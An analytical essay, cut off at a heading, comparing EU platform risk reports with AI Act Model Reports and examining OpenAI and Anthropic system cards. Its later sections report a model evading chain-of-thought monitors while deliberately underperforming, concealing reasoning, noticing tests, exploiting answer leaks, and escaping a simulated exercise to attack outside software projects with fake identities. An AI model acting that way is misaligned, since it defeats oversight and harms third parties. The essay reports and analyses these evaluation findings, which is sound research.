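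Vague reports can also create legal risk. Failing to assess a risk properly is a breach of the DSA, which allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for model providers. After an accident, a detailed record of tests and safeguards might be a company's best defence. The company therefore has to weigh the harm that a specific passage could do it against the chance that a regulator will punish a vague one. Its lawyers will win the argument for general text unless regulators reject vague reports, which would give the lawyers a reason to ask engineers for figures.

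### What a supervisor can check

An AI Office official can quickly check whether a Model Report arrived on time, whether outside evaluators tested the model, and whether the report has a section on each risk the Code names. Checking the level of risk is much harder. To decide whether the safeguards make a biological attack unlikely, the official might have to repeat the tests, consult biologists and judge how attackers would behave. It is also easier to prove in court that a document is missing than that an estimate is poor. The Commission's case over TikTok's Lite Rewards programme, for example, concerned a missing assessment.

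If officials mostly check procedure, companies will mostly supply it. Scholars have described versions of this problem in at least three settings.

In *Working law* (2016), Edelman examines why women and minorities remain underrepresented and tend to earn less in American workplaces, even though virtually all companies have adopted policies against discrimination since Congress passed the Civil Rights Act. Edelman argues that the law was so broad that managers were left to decide what it meant from day to day. They introduced policies, training programmes and diversity offices, many of which changed little. Courts then began to treat these structures as signs of fair practice without examining whether they worked, so the companies' own idea of compliance became part of the law. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, and scholars call the structures that stand in for real change symbolic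 compliance.

The same sequence could happen under the AI Act without anyone having to show that the risk has fallen. Providers would write their Safety and Security Frameworks, and over time the documents would come to look alike. The AI Office would treat a complete Framework as good practice, and a later version of the Code would adopt the common format.

Waldman found every stage of Edelman's process in privacy law, which is a closer precedent because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also makes companies assess the effects of their own products. Compliance staff decided what vague privacy rules meant, and the clear rules focused so heavily on process that software could generate the required records. Waldman told the legal scholar Daniel Solove in an interview that technology companies are "really good at neutering process into check-box compliance".

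Supervisors can come to think in the same way as the companies that Edelman and Waldman describe. In their *Introduction* to regulatory managerialism, Cohen and Waldman (2023) describe how the modern regulatory state has adopted the methods of corporate management. Regulators prefer guidance to binding rules and negotiation to litigation, and they delegate some of their work to private firms. Supporters value the flexibility and sceptics think the state is abandoning its job, but Cohen and Waldman argue that both have overlooked the techniques and habits of thought that come with this style of regulation. The Code of Practice shares much of this style, since it is voluntary and relies on companies to assess themselves. An AI Office that works this way might read a Model Report much as the provider's own compliance team would, checking whether each process is in place.

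The third setting is Britain in the 1990s, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, called the result the audit society. An auditor can't easily observe good teaching or good medical care, so the auditor checks whether the organisation has a system for monitoring them. The organisation then puts effort into systems that are easy to audit. EY's audits of the platforms look similar, because they give sample sizes but don't explain the checks.

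Anyone who finds a thin report can apply these theories after the fact and call it symbolic compliance, so it matters that some critics expected thin reports beforehand. The Mozilla Foundation warned of "compliance theatre" on the day the platforms submitted their first assessments to the Commission. Four months before most of those assessments became public, Griffin (2024) argued in *What do we talk about when we talk about risk?* that the system would strengthen the power of companies and states to decide which harms count.

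*Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) was more hopeful, and described how the DSA could create a "virtuous loop" for addressing the social harms of content moderation. The pessimists' predictions have been more accurate so far, although a loop needs several rounds to show results. Their warnings also did not identify which parts of the reports would be weak.

A more serious weakness is that the theories can't be used to predict when symbolic compliance will prevail. They can't easily explain why Snapchat was precise about some matters and vague about others. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, accepts the basic mechanism but notes that managerial versions of the law are not always harmful. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, likewise concedes that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values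 and may even enhance them. Waldman thinks privacy law can still change course if regulators stop deferring to corporate structures.

Some older industries are a more direct counterexample, because their companies also write about their own risks and the reports have not generally become empty. The operator of a nuclear power station typically has to present a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough to run, and the regulator can refuse permission. Aircraft manufacturers must show that failures that would destroy an airliner are extremely improbable, which regulators generally take to mean about one in a billion flight hours.

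But even a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

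Nuclear and aviation regulators have long accident records, agreed measures of failure and the power to withhold approval before anyone uses the product. The AI Office mostly lacks these advantages. The AI Act, for example, does not require a model provider to wait for the Office's approval before release. Safety cases therefore show that companies can write useful reports about their own risks, but not that AI developers will do so under the present rules.

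### The choices that the Code leaves open

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Code does not give even a demanding supervisor a sufficient standard for judging reports. It names the stages at which providers must disclose something, but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Providers must justify the level of risk they accept, but they decide how much to justify and what makes a justification adequate. As a result, she writes, a provider "can meet requirements while disclosing little".

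*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from several countries and found a similar gap. The documents set out the structure of a risk assessment in detail but gave companies too little guidance on how to carry one out.

This freedom could lead to a circular report. A provider might promise in its Framework not to release a model that gives "significant" help to an untrained attacker, and then decide for itself what "significant" means. It could choose a test, stop testing when it thinks it has seen enough, and conclude in the Model Report that the help was not significant. The AI Office could confirm that the model met the criterion, but nobody outside the company would have decided whether the criterion was a good one. Martino Lena argues that hiring more experts wouldn't solve this, because they would still be grading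 the model against the provider's standard. She also argues that many of these decisions, such as how to count a model's refusals when testing what it can do, are value judgements that look technical.

Her article gives the forecast only limited support. She thinks the choices she discusses may all be defensible, and she found her examples in public documents. One is OpenAI's statement that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor, which is more candid than most of what the platforms wrote about their products. She objects that readers can't tell which decisions were value judgements or compare them across companies. The platforms' reports lacked results, but the kind of report that worries her could contain many results that depend on unexplained choices. Such a report might pass the forecast's test and still be hard to judge.

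Martino Lena also proposes a remedy that would preserve providers' discretion. The AI Office would publish a list of the points in a model's life where value judgements arise, and providers would record each decision and the principles behind it. Officials could then see which companies consistently differed from the others and ask why. She would like the next revision of the Code to include this. In the meantime, the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

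### Assessing a technology that nobody fully understands

Even if providers were candid and the Code were precise, Khutsishvili (2025) would still see a problem in how the AI Act defines risk, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Her paper, *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, traces this definition to law and insurance, where people assume they can foresee harms and assign them reasonable probabilities. General-purpose AI models fit those assumptions badly, because their outputs vary and the harm depends on a complicated social setting. A conventional risk assessment can therefore give regulators "a false sense of confidence".

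Khutsishvili also objects that the Act treats systemic risk mainly as a technical property of the model. She expects this to steer companies towards technical compliance measures, while the institutions and settings that determine whether harm occurs get less attention. She draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that bureaucracies rely on formal rules and clear categories. In her view, the Act fixes categories that AI researchers still dispute.

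A provider that can't estimate the probability of a harm still has to write something in that part of the report. It might describe its procedures, as many platforms did, or give a figure it can't support. Only describing procedures would confirm the forecast that AI developers' reports will repeat the pattern. Giving an unsupported figure is arguably closer to Khutsishvili's concern, because an exact but unreliable number is more likely to reassure a regulator than boilerplate is. Her article doesn't mention the DSA or predict that AI developers' reports will be vague.

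Khutsishvili's argument is also too general. A provider can measure how often its model completes one step of a cyberattack without knowing how many people will attempt one. It could report that measurement and say that the number of attempts is unknown, which would be more informative to the AI Office than reporting nothing or inventing a figure for the total risk. Her warning applies more strongly to risks that nobody has found a way to measure even partly.

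### Which premises the forecast needs

The forecast could still be right even if most of these arguments were wrong. AI developers might write vague reports even if the two laws had little in common. They might also choose not to share what they knew, even if AI were perfectly well understood.

Providers could repeat the pattern just to save effort, even if they didn't fear creating evidence against themselves. To show that a safeguard works, a provider has to test the model with and without it, check the results and explain them. Describing the review process takes far less work, so a company with nothing to hide might still do that instead if nobody objected.

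The forecast depends on providers being free to write general text and on the AI Office accepting it. If the Code required providers to state what share of dangerous requests a model answered before and after the safeguards were in place, a description of procedures would not be enough. Even under the present Code, the AI Office could send back any report that did not give the size of a risk, and providers would soon learn to include it.

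Martino Lena's analysis suggests that the freedom exists. Much less is known about what the AI Office will accept, because its enforcement powers began only in August 2026. The theories of managerialism and symbolic compliance give reasons to expect leniency, but they come from other fields and can't establish how this office will behave. The office may also be stricter about some risks than others. Officials can ask for a missing test result when they know a test exists, but they will find it harder to reject a general discussion of a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

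## The case that the AI rules will produce better reports

The final text of the *Code of Practice* (2025) requires a provider that signs it to include in each Model Report test results, samples of what the model produced during the tests, and a comparison that shows how much the safeguards reduce each risk. On paper, then, the provider cannot just describe its procedures. The DSA requires none of this evidence by name. Defenders of the Code therefore expect AI developers to write better reports than the platforms did, even though the AI Act and the DSA both leave the assessment to the company.

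Henry Papadatos, who commented on the Code during its drafting, makes much of this case in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Siméon Campos adds a point about structure in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. A rule can prescribe the steps a company takes, or it can set a goal and let someone verify that the company has reached it. Campos argues that the Code takes the second approach. Every smaller duty serves the main duty to keep risk acceptable, so a company gains little by performing one step for show. (Papadatos thanks Campos for feedback on his essay, so these are not two independent opinions.)

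However, the DSA also has a goal. Article 35 requires mitigations to be effective, yet platforms published reports without evidence that theirs were. The Code differs by requiring companies to do and write down more on the way to the goal.

### From identifying a risk to releasing the model

The provider first lists the risks that its model could create. It considers broad types of harm, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, and always includes four risks that the Code specifies, among them mass manipulation and help with biological weapons. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

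The Code requires providers to write risk scenarios, which is meant to prevent vague risk statements. Article 34 of the DSA also gave platforms a list of risks, but it didn't require scenarios. Under the Code, providers must write at least something like Zalando's account of how personalisation might lead to harm, although they decide how many scenarios to write and in how much detail.

The provider then analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, for example from incident databases and expert interviews, and by testing the model. These tests, called model evaluations, range from sets of questions to human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. The Code requires results that are accurate within the test, informative about the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Testers must also draw out the model's full ability, a practice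 called elicitation, at least as well as a realistic attacker could. Otherwise a low score might mean that they had used the model badly, or that the model had detected the test and underperformed.

The evaluations must also cover the safeguards, including how well they hold up when someone tries to get around them. The DSA doesn't require such a test, so Google could list YouTube's bedtime reminders without evidence that they worked. An AI provider that relied on an untested safeguard would have skipped a required step. These rules target the lack of metrics and of evidence that mitigations work.

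A test score measures only what a model can do, and an attacker also needs a target, materials and a motive. The provider therefore has to trace the path from the model's capabilities to the harm, which the Code calls risk modelling, and then estimate how probable and severe that harm is. Papadatos considers this a major advance, because AI companies have typically only compared test scores with a capability threshold. The DSA prescribes no such steps. According to the DSA Observatory's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework*, the platforms used "diverse and inconsistent methodologies".

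The provider also has to decide how much risk is too much and write that limit into its Framework before release. For each of the four specified risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next one. When it applies the tiers, it adds a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that attackers defeat.

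No platform had to do anything similar. YouTube, for instance, never had to state in advance what share of minors watching after midnight would lead it to change the product. CSET considers it critical to commit in advance because doing so stops a company from relaxing its standards as a release approaches. A threshold also helps readers interpret a number, as a stated target would have done for TikTok's count of users who had filtered out hashtags or keywords.

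Finally, the provider may release the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold the model back, restrict it, or add safeguards and reassess. The Code is stricter here than the AI Act, which lets the provider choose which risks to reduce. The DSA sets no criterion that a new feature must meet before launch.

### What a Model Report must contain

The core of a Model Report is a "detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", which must include details of the safety margins. The provider must also set out "the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which" this justification "would no longer hold", and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

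The conditions are hard to write in boilerplate. A company can call its safeguards robust without knowing much about them, but to explain what would make them fail, it has to know what its conclusion depends on. It might be assuming that attackers lack a certain tool or that nobody has stolen the model. The provider must also update the report if one of the conditions comes true, whereas nothing a platform writes in its risk report commits it to reassessing anything.

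Other required contents match the five defects in the platforms' reports quite closely.

| Defect in the platforms' reports | What the DSA requires | What a Model Report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Vague risk statements | An assessment that takes account of severity and probability | An estimate of severity and probability for each risk, with reasons |
| No metrics | No particular data | All relevant test results, the methods and scoring, human scores for comparison where applicable, and random samples |
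| No evidence that mitigations work | Effective mitigations | The risk with safeguards in place, compared with the risk from the model at full ability; the safeguards' limitations |
| Silence on the firm's own design | An examination of the service's design and its algorithms | How the company built and trained the model, how the model tends to behave, and the standing instructions it runs under |
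| Little change between rounds | A new assessment every year and before critical new features | Updates at least every six months for the most capable models, with a log of what changed and why |

The comparison in the third row addresses the best-documented failure, which is that Facebook could lower its risk tiers without showing what any single measure had achieved. An AI provider must compare the risk with safeguards to the risk "with the model fully elicited". Its testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so they can measure the difference.

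The random samples could be just as useful. A provider must include at least five inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. An official can then see whether a test of "cyberattack skills" had the model break into a realistic network or answer multiple-choice questions.

The Code has less of an advantage over the DSA in getting companies to examine their own design choices. The DSA also covers design, but most platforms wrote about misuse instead. AI providers could likewise fill in the Code's headings by describing how they trained the model, without considering whether their choices had made it more dangerous.

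A large company should be able to supply all this at little extra cost. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, estimated in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a company already managing its major risks would need at most one more programme manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer. He made one exception, for a staffing target that the drafters later dropped. System cards already covered much of the required information. If he is right, providers have less reason than platforms to write general text just to save effort, because they have run the tests anyway.

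### A score close to the threshold

To see how much difference the requirements could make, suppose a provider's Framework sets a cyberattack tier at 60 successes on 100 tasks, each a step in breaking into a company's network. The provider's new model completes 54.

In a compliance document, a provider could cover this in one sentence, stating truthfully that it tested the model rigorously and found that the model remained below the threshold. The Code would require the provider to explain much more.

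It would start with how certain the score is. If the tasks are a random sample of such steps, a score of 54 out of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at the 95% level. The model's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 64%, a range that includes the threshold.

The report would also have to describe how hard the testers tried. If they gave the model one attempt at each task and a real attacker could make ten, then the score of 54 is too low. The score may also rise after release. If the provider's previous model gained seven points within a few months as users built better tools around it, the same gain would take the new model to 61.

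The safety margin exists for such cases. If the Framework sets the margin at ten points, the provider has to treat any score of 50 or more as though the model had reached the tier, and introduce the safeguards listed for that tier. Suppose the provider adds a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, then asks outside testers to get round it. With the filter on, the model completes 6 tasks for an ordinary user, but 19 for the testers after two weeks of trying. The report would give all three numbers. The 19 is the most informative about what a determined attacker could do, and a company that wanted to look good would be most tempted to leave it out.

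Even then, the AI Office would need the risk modelling to interpret the 19. Help with 19 steps may not matter much if an attack requires every step, but it could matter a great deal if amateurs usually fail at those 19.

The provider would then justify releasing the model and list what would undermine that justification. For example, someone might publish an easy way around the filter, a new tool might raise the unfiltered score to 70, or a thief might copy the model and run it without the filter. If any of these happened, the provider would have to revise the report.

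Officials might still think that 60 was too high a threshold or that two weeks was too short for the outside testers, but they could challenge those specific choices. With the one-sentence version, they could only ask what "rigorously" meant.

### Three premises to test

The Code can require good reports, but the expectation that providers will write them depends on three premises.

*Technical evaluations make reports more concrete.* This holds only if providers disclose their results and methods, and if readers can learn something about the risk from them. A score of 54 is exact, but it is worthless if the tasks don't resemble real attacks. The premise also applies only to risks that a company can test. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) points out that the Code's specified risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns. Fundamental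 rights barely feature, except under manipulation, where the Code overlaps with the DSA. The two sets of reports will therefore mainly cover different subjects. If AI developers do write better reports, it may be because their subject is easier to measure rather than because their rules are better.

*A small group of firms is easier to scrutinize.* The independent experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. With so few companies to supervise, the AI Office could read every report closely and ask one provider why it had omitted a figure that another had supplied.

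This contrast with the DSA is weaker than it sounds, because few companies wrote the DSA reports too. Several of the 19 services that the Knight-Georgetown Institute reviewed belong to the same companies, and at most 15 companies wrote the 19 reports that Sekwenz and colleagues examined. That is within the range the drafters had in mind for AI. A small number of firms makes close scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the platforms' reports were still poor.

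The number could also grow. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović and Soder, 2025) estimated that the AI Act's computing threshold would already capture about 33 models. (Prović works at the AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity.) The drafters warned of hundreds within a few years unless the Commission changed the rule. One company can have several such models, so the number of reports may rise faster than the number of providers.

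*Early engagement by the AI Office sets expectations.* Platforms wrote their first reports with little guidance. In *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, published by the Brussels think tank CERRE, a researcher recalls calling in 2023 for benchmarks to establish what "good" looks like.

The AI Office can make its expectations known before a model's release. A provider must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before release and give the Office access within five business days of confirming it, which leaves at least a week to raise concerns. The Model Report is due by release. A provider that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days, but it must immediately send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The Office can therefore object to a vague passage before the provider gets used to writing that way.

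For this to work, the Office has to read what it receives, respond, and tell other providers what it expects. Prović and Soder think the Code will give officials their first real view of how leading AI companies manage risk, but only if the Office has enough technical expertise to use it. The drafters thought the Office needed many more staff.

### What the text leaves to the provider

The most obvious objection to the Code is that its drafters removed the performance indicators. Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act calls for codes of practice to include such indicators "as appropriate", and for companies to report their results against them. The second draft of the Code had indicators, some with numerical targets. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed them, explaining that the drafters had "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". *Copyright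 and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that some of the indicators moved into the main text.

The AI Office lost a way to obtain the same figure from every company. But the indicators Brundage discusses measured effort rather than risk. For the highest risk tiers, one set a target for engineering hours spent on elicitation of 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest non-safety project. Brundage wanted it scrapped because a large company would have had to nearly double its engineering staff or drastically cut its other work. Another set a target for large companies of 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. A company could have met both targets without learning how dangerous its model was. An indicator of results, such as the share of attacks that get past the safeguards under a common test, would be more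 useful, but the final Code has none.

A second weakness is that the Code lets providers estimate risk in words. Its examples include a score of "moderate" and a rating that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Pinterest rated its risks in much the same way. If a provider has tested for a risk, the AI Office can compare the rating with the test results in the report. For other risks, it may have little more evidence than readers of Pinterest's report had.

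Providers also set their own thresholds, which Papadatos concedes. He would like regulators to set explicit limits eventually, as they do in aviation, but he thinks AI risk management is too immature for them to do so for every risk.

The advance commitment is also looser than the Code's defenders suggest. The Framework must be final two weeks before release, and by then a provider will probably have seen early test results. The provider can revise the Framework later, and the Code does not forbid it to raise a threshold. In the earlier example, it could move the cyberattack tier from 60 to 70. CSET therefore goes too far in stating that providers cannot adjust their tolerance flexibly before a release. But the provider could not hide the change, because it would have to explain it in a log and send the AI Office the new version within five business days.

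Much of the freedom providers still have comes from the words "appropriate" and "state of the art". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Code rarely prescribes a particular test or safeguard. Providers choose measures they consider suitable and justify their choice, which keeps the Code adaptable but invites different interpretations and makes enforcement harder. The glossary defines a best practice as one "accepted amongst providers", so companies' own habits help define what the rules require, and Edelman's process could occur here too. The Code partly guards against this by often requiring the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice.

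METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has already published sample text that any developer may reuse. The text, in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is based mainly on the Code. Shared wording does little harm in a Framework but would be a warning sign in a Model Report.

The rules on outside evaluation also have gaps. Papadatos welcomes the requirement for independent testing as an answer to the complaint that companies evaluate themselves. But the provider chooses the evaluator and only has to explain its choice, and in two situations it doesn't need an outside evaluator.

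A developer needs no outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one. The earlier model may date from before the Code and may never have had a Model Report. This exemption should rarely apply to the most advanced models, because the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of ability, apart from negligible or harmless differences.

The other exemption applies when a provider has searched for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. The provider may then proceed without them if it takes the added uncertainty into account. This exemption is more worrying, because few organisations can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The DSA's yearly audits allow no such exemption, but DSA auditors check compliance, whereas outside evaluators under the Code test the model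 itself.

Brundage suggested relying less on documents and having outside assessors join a company as "employees for a week" every few months, then report to the EU themselves. He worried that staff who should be making models safer would spend their time documenting the work, and that inefficient paperwork would damage safety's reputation inside companies. Under the final Code, the company still writes the report.

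Some models will have no Model Report. According to Papadatos, the Code doesn't cover models that a company uses only for its own research, which he considers a crucial gap in addressing the risk of losing control of AI. The Code also doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it. Gardhouse and colleagues counted 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, whose Facebook and Instagram reports received the lowest ratings from Liberties and EPD, was not among them. If Meta releases a model with systemic risk, it has to satisfy Article 55 another way, but it hasn't committed to explaining what would prove its judgement wrong.

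## What AI developers' safety reports show so far

Developers send Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders have to test the forecast on the closest public documents, which are system cards and the longer risk reports that some developers also publish. Two system cards are especially useful because they came out a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted customers. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later.

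Neither card is a Model Report. A company largely decides what goes into a system card and writes it for customers and journalists as well as experts. OpenAI and Anthropic are only two of the Code's 24 signatories. Their cards can show whether technical evaluations make a report concrete when a company is willing to publish the results, but they can't show what a reluctant provider would send the AI Office.

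### Test results and the decisions they supported

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities on its own scale and requires extra safeguards for those rated "High" or "Critical". Anthropic sets separate thresholds for different risks. In both system cards, a reader can usually follow a finding to the decision it supported.

| Developer and risk | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: help with known biological threats | Astra passed the threshold on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, after an adjustment for refusals | Treat the model as High and apply the matching safeguards |
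| OpenAI: help with new biological threats | Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests, for example scoring 0.40 against 0.60 on predicting how a protein functions | Do not treat the model as Critical |
| OpenAI: cyberattacks | Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system without expert guidance | Rate the model Critical and strengthen its safeguards |
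| OpenAI: speeding up AI research | Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which was below the threshold | Do not rate the model High |
| Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons | The model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts | Keep the biological safeguards of the previous model |
| Anthropic: manipulation | The model scored in the range of the second risk tier on a simulated influence campaign | Class the result as inconclusive |
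| Anthropic: harmful actions by the model itself | Incidents during cybersecurity tests made the company less certain | Raise the risk from "very low" to "low" |

The cybersecurity rating shows how specific such a report can be. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws, and took no part in the research. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The security firm Irregular got more mixed results in its own tests. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest and never broke into a fully hardened target.

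A cautious lawyer could have used Irregular's results to argue for a lower rating, but OpenAI chose the higher one. Before the launch, it announced that only a group of testers would initially be able to use Astra for advanced security work.

The cards also compare quite well with the platforms' reports on the best documented of the five defects, the lack of evidence that mitigations work. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, with and without a policy telling them to ask the user before consequential actions such as purchases. With the policy, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the new one, Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. Google's reports on YouTube contain no such comparison for bedtime reminders.

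Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a test exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw. It completed 92% for approved security professionals, for whom OpenAI relaxes the safeguards. The difference shows roughly how much the standard safeguards block when users ask openly, but gives little indication of how well they work against users who try to get around them.

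Platforms wrote mostly about misuse, whereas OpenAI also looks for causes of risk in its own training. It reports that Astra's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward the model for how its reasoning looked, and it is still investigating why the ability grew. Anthropic includes a section on cheating and lying in its training environments.

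Both companies are much vaguer about training data, which they describe in terms that would fit almost any large model. OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets", and Anthropic says it used a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data.

The structure of Anthropic's cards also includes some boilerplate. The company's June, July and September 2026 cards all introduce "a set of pre-deployment evaluations in the following areas", followed by similar headings. But the findings under the headings change, and so do the tests. OpenAI replaced two biological tests for Astra because they were no longer very informative. Both companies also publish corrections. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores after finding a configuration error, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a correction about which data the company had used to train for one benchmark.

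### Three decisions behind the results

Martino Lena illustrates her argument about unmarked value judgements with three decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic.

#### Counting refusals as correct answers

OpenAI asked Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological weapons. OpenAI set the threshold at 80%, the score of a panel of experts when each question's most common answer is taken as the panel's. Astra answered 63% correctly, but it declined many questions because OpenAI trains it to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal doesn't show whether Astra knew the answer. OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%.

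That adjustment raised the number of correct answers from 38 to 54. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, instead leaves refused questions out of its own scores. Doing the same here would give roughly 38 out of 44, or 86%. Either adjustment moves Astra's score from below the threshold to above it.

Martino Lena sees this as a choice about whether a company would rather overestimate a dangerous ability or miss it. She objects that the card does not distinguish this choice from a technical decision. That criticism is a little harsh, since OpenAI gives both scores and explains that it wanted a conservative upper bound. The choice probably did not affect the overall rating either, because Astra passed two of the other three tests without any adjustment.

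The adjustment makes it harder to compare models over time. If a new model refuses more often, its adjusted score can rise even if it is no more capable. OpenAI acknowledges this and attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training. Better testing could remove some of the ambiguity. For the more extreme biological risks, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra that was not trained to refuse.

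#### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

Astra usually reasons in writing before it acts, and OpenAI's automated monitors read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but they have become less reliable. In one test, OpenAI told its models to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A chain-of-thought monitor caught nearly all of these cases with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI writes that if Astra secretly did badly on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

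The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a related change in how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing down any reasoning. It measured difficulty by the time a person would need. Astra could solve problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model can do more without writing, a monitor has less reasoning to read.

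OpenAI released Astra anyway. It argued mainly that Astra had broken rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It also noted that it had found the evasion mostly by instructing the model to evade. In its sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning detected nearly every attempt.

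However, a model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long OpenAI let it reason. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence either way. OpenAI tried to address this in a simulation of its own staff's coding work by excluding cases in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. But this excludes only cases in which a model puts its awareness into words, and Astra has become better at keeping things out of its written reasoning. The loss of monitorability therefore also weakens the evidence that OpenAI used to justify accepting that loss.

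The card shows how much monitorability fell, but not how much further it would have to fall before OpenAI would stop a release. OpenAI promises not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that the model is aligned, but it gives no figure for the limit.

#### Withholding a model from a government tester

Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena thinks either decision could have reflected good faith, commercial judgement or outside pressure. She is concerned that access depends on the company's goodwill when regulators should be ensuring it.

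AISI's tests of Astra show what such access can add. AISI put the model in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing identities and trying to slip malicious code into the projects. With an explicit ban, Astra went beyond the exercise in 2 of 500 runs. It often suspected that the environment was simulated, so AISI was unsure how far the results would apply to the real world.

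OpenAI included these findings in its card, although they complicate its claim that Astra is better aligned. Outside testers also evaluated Mythos 5.1, including METR, whose findings on automated AI research agreed with Anthropic's. But readers have no pre-release AISI results for Mythos 5.1 to compare with those for Astra. The Code might not have prevented this, because it lets providers choose their evaluators.

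### From a test score to an acceptable risk

Most of the forecast does not fit the two cards. They report findings as well as procedures, reuse little text when presenting results, and sometimes show that a mitigation works poorly. The rest of the forecast fits them much better, because a reader can finish either card without knowing how large a risk is.

In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) examines how a test result becomes a claim about a model's capability, remaining risk or fitness for release. Each claim needs evidence beyond the test result, as Astra's biological results illustrate.

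#### From score to capability

Astra did well on 60 difficult questions, scoring 90% if one accepts the adjustment for refusals, but this does not establish that a novice using Astra could complete the laboratory work. OpenAI connects the score to laboratory work by hypothesizing that practical knowledge and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for a novice. It adds that laboratory studies comparing people with and without the model may change its conclusion.

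A score can also be an inaccurate measure of a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on one hacking benchmark, but OpenAI suspects the result is too high because the model may have seen some of the vulnerabilities in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, some intermediate versions of the model worked out part of the answer from a software setting whose name included "single_true".

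The thresholds involve judgement too. For three of the four tests on new biological threats, OpenAI writes that setting a threshold is "difficult". It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and in one case also on a statistical baseline. Expert opinion is a reasonable starting point for a new test, but when Astra scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, nobody can translate the 0.20 gap into a difference in danger.

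#### From capability to likelihood

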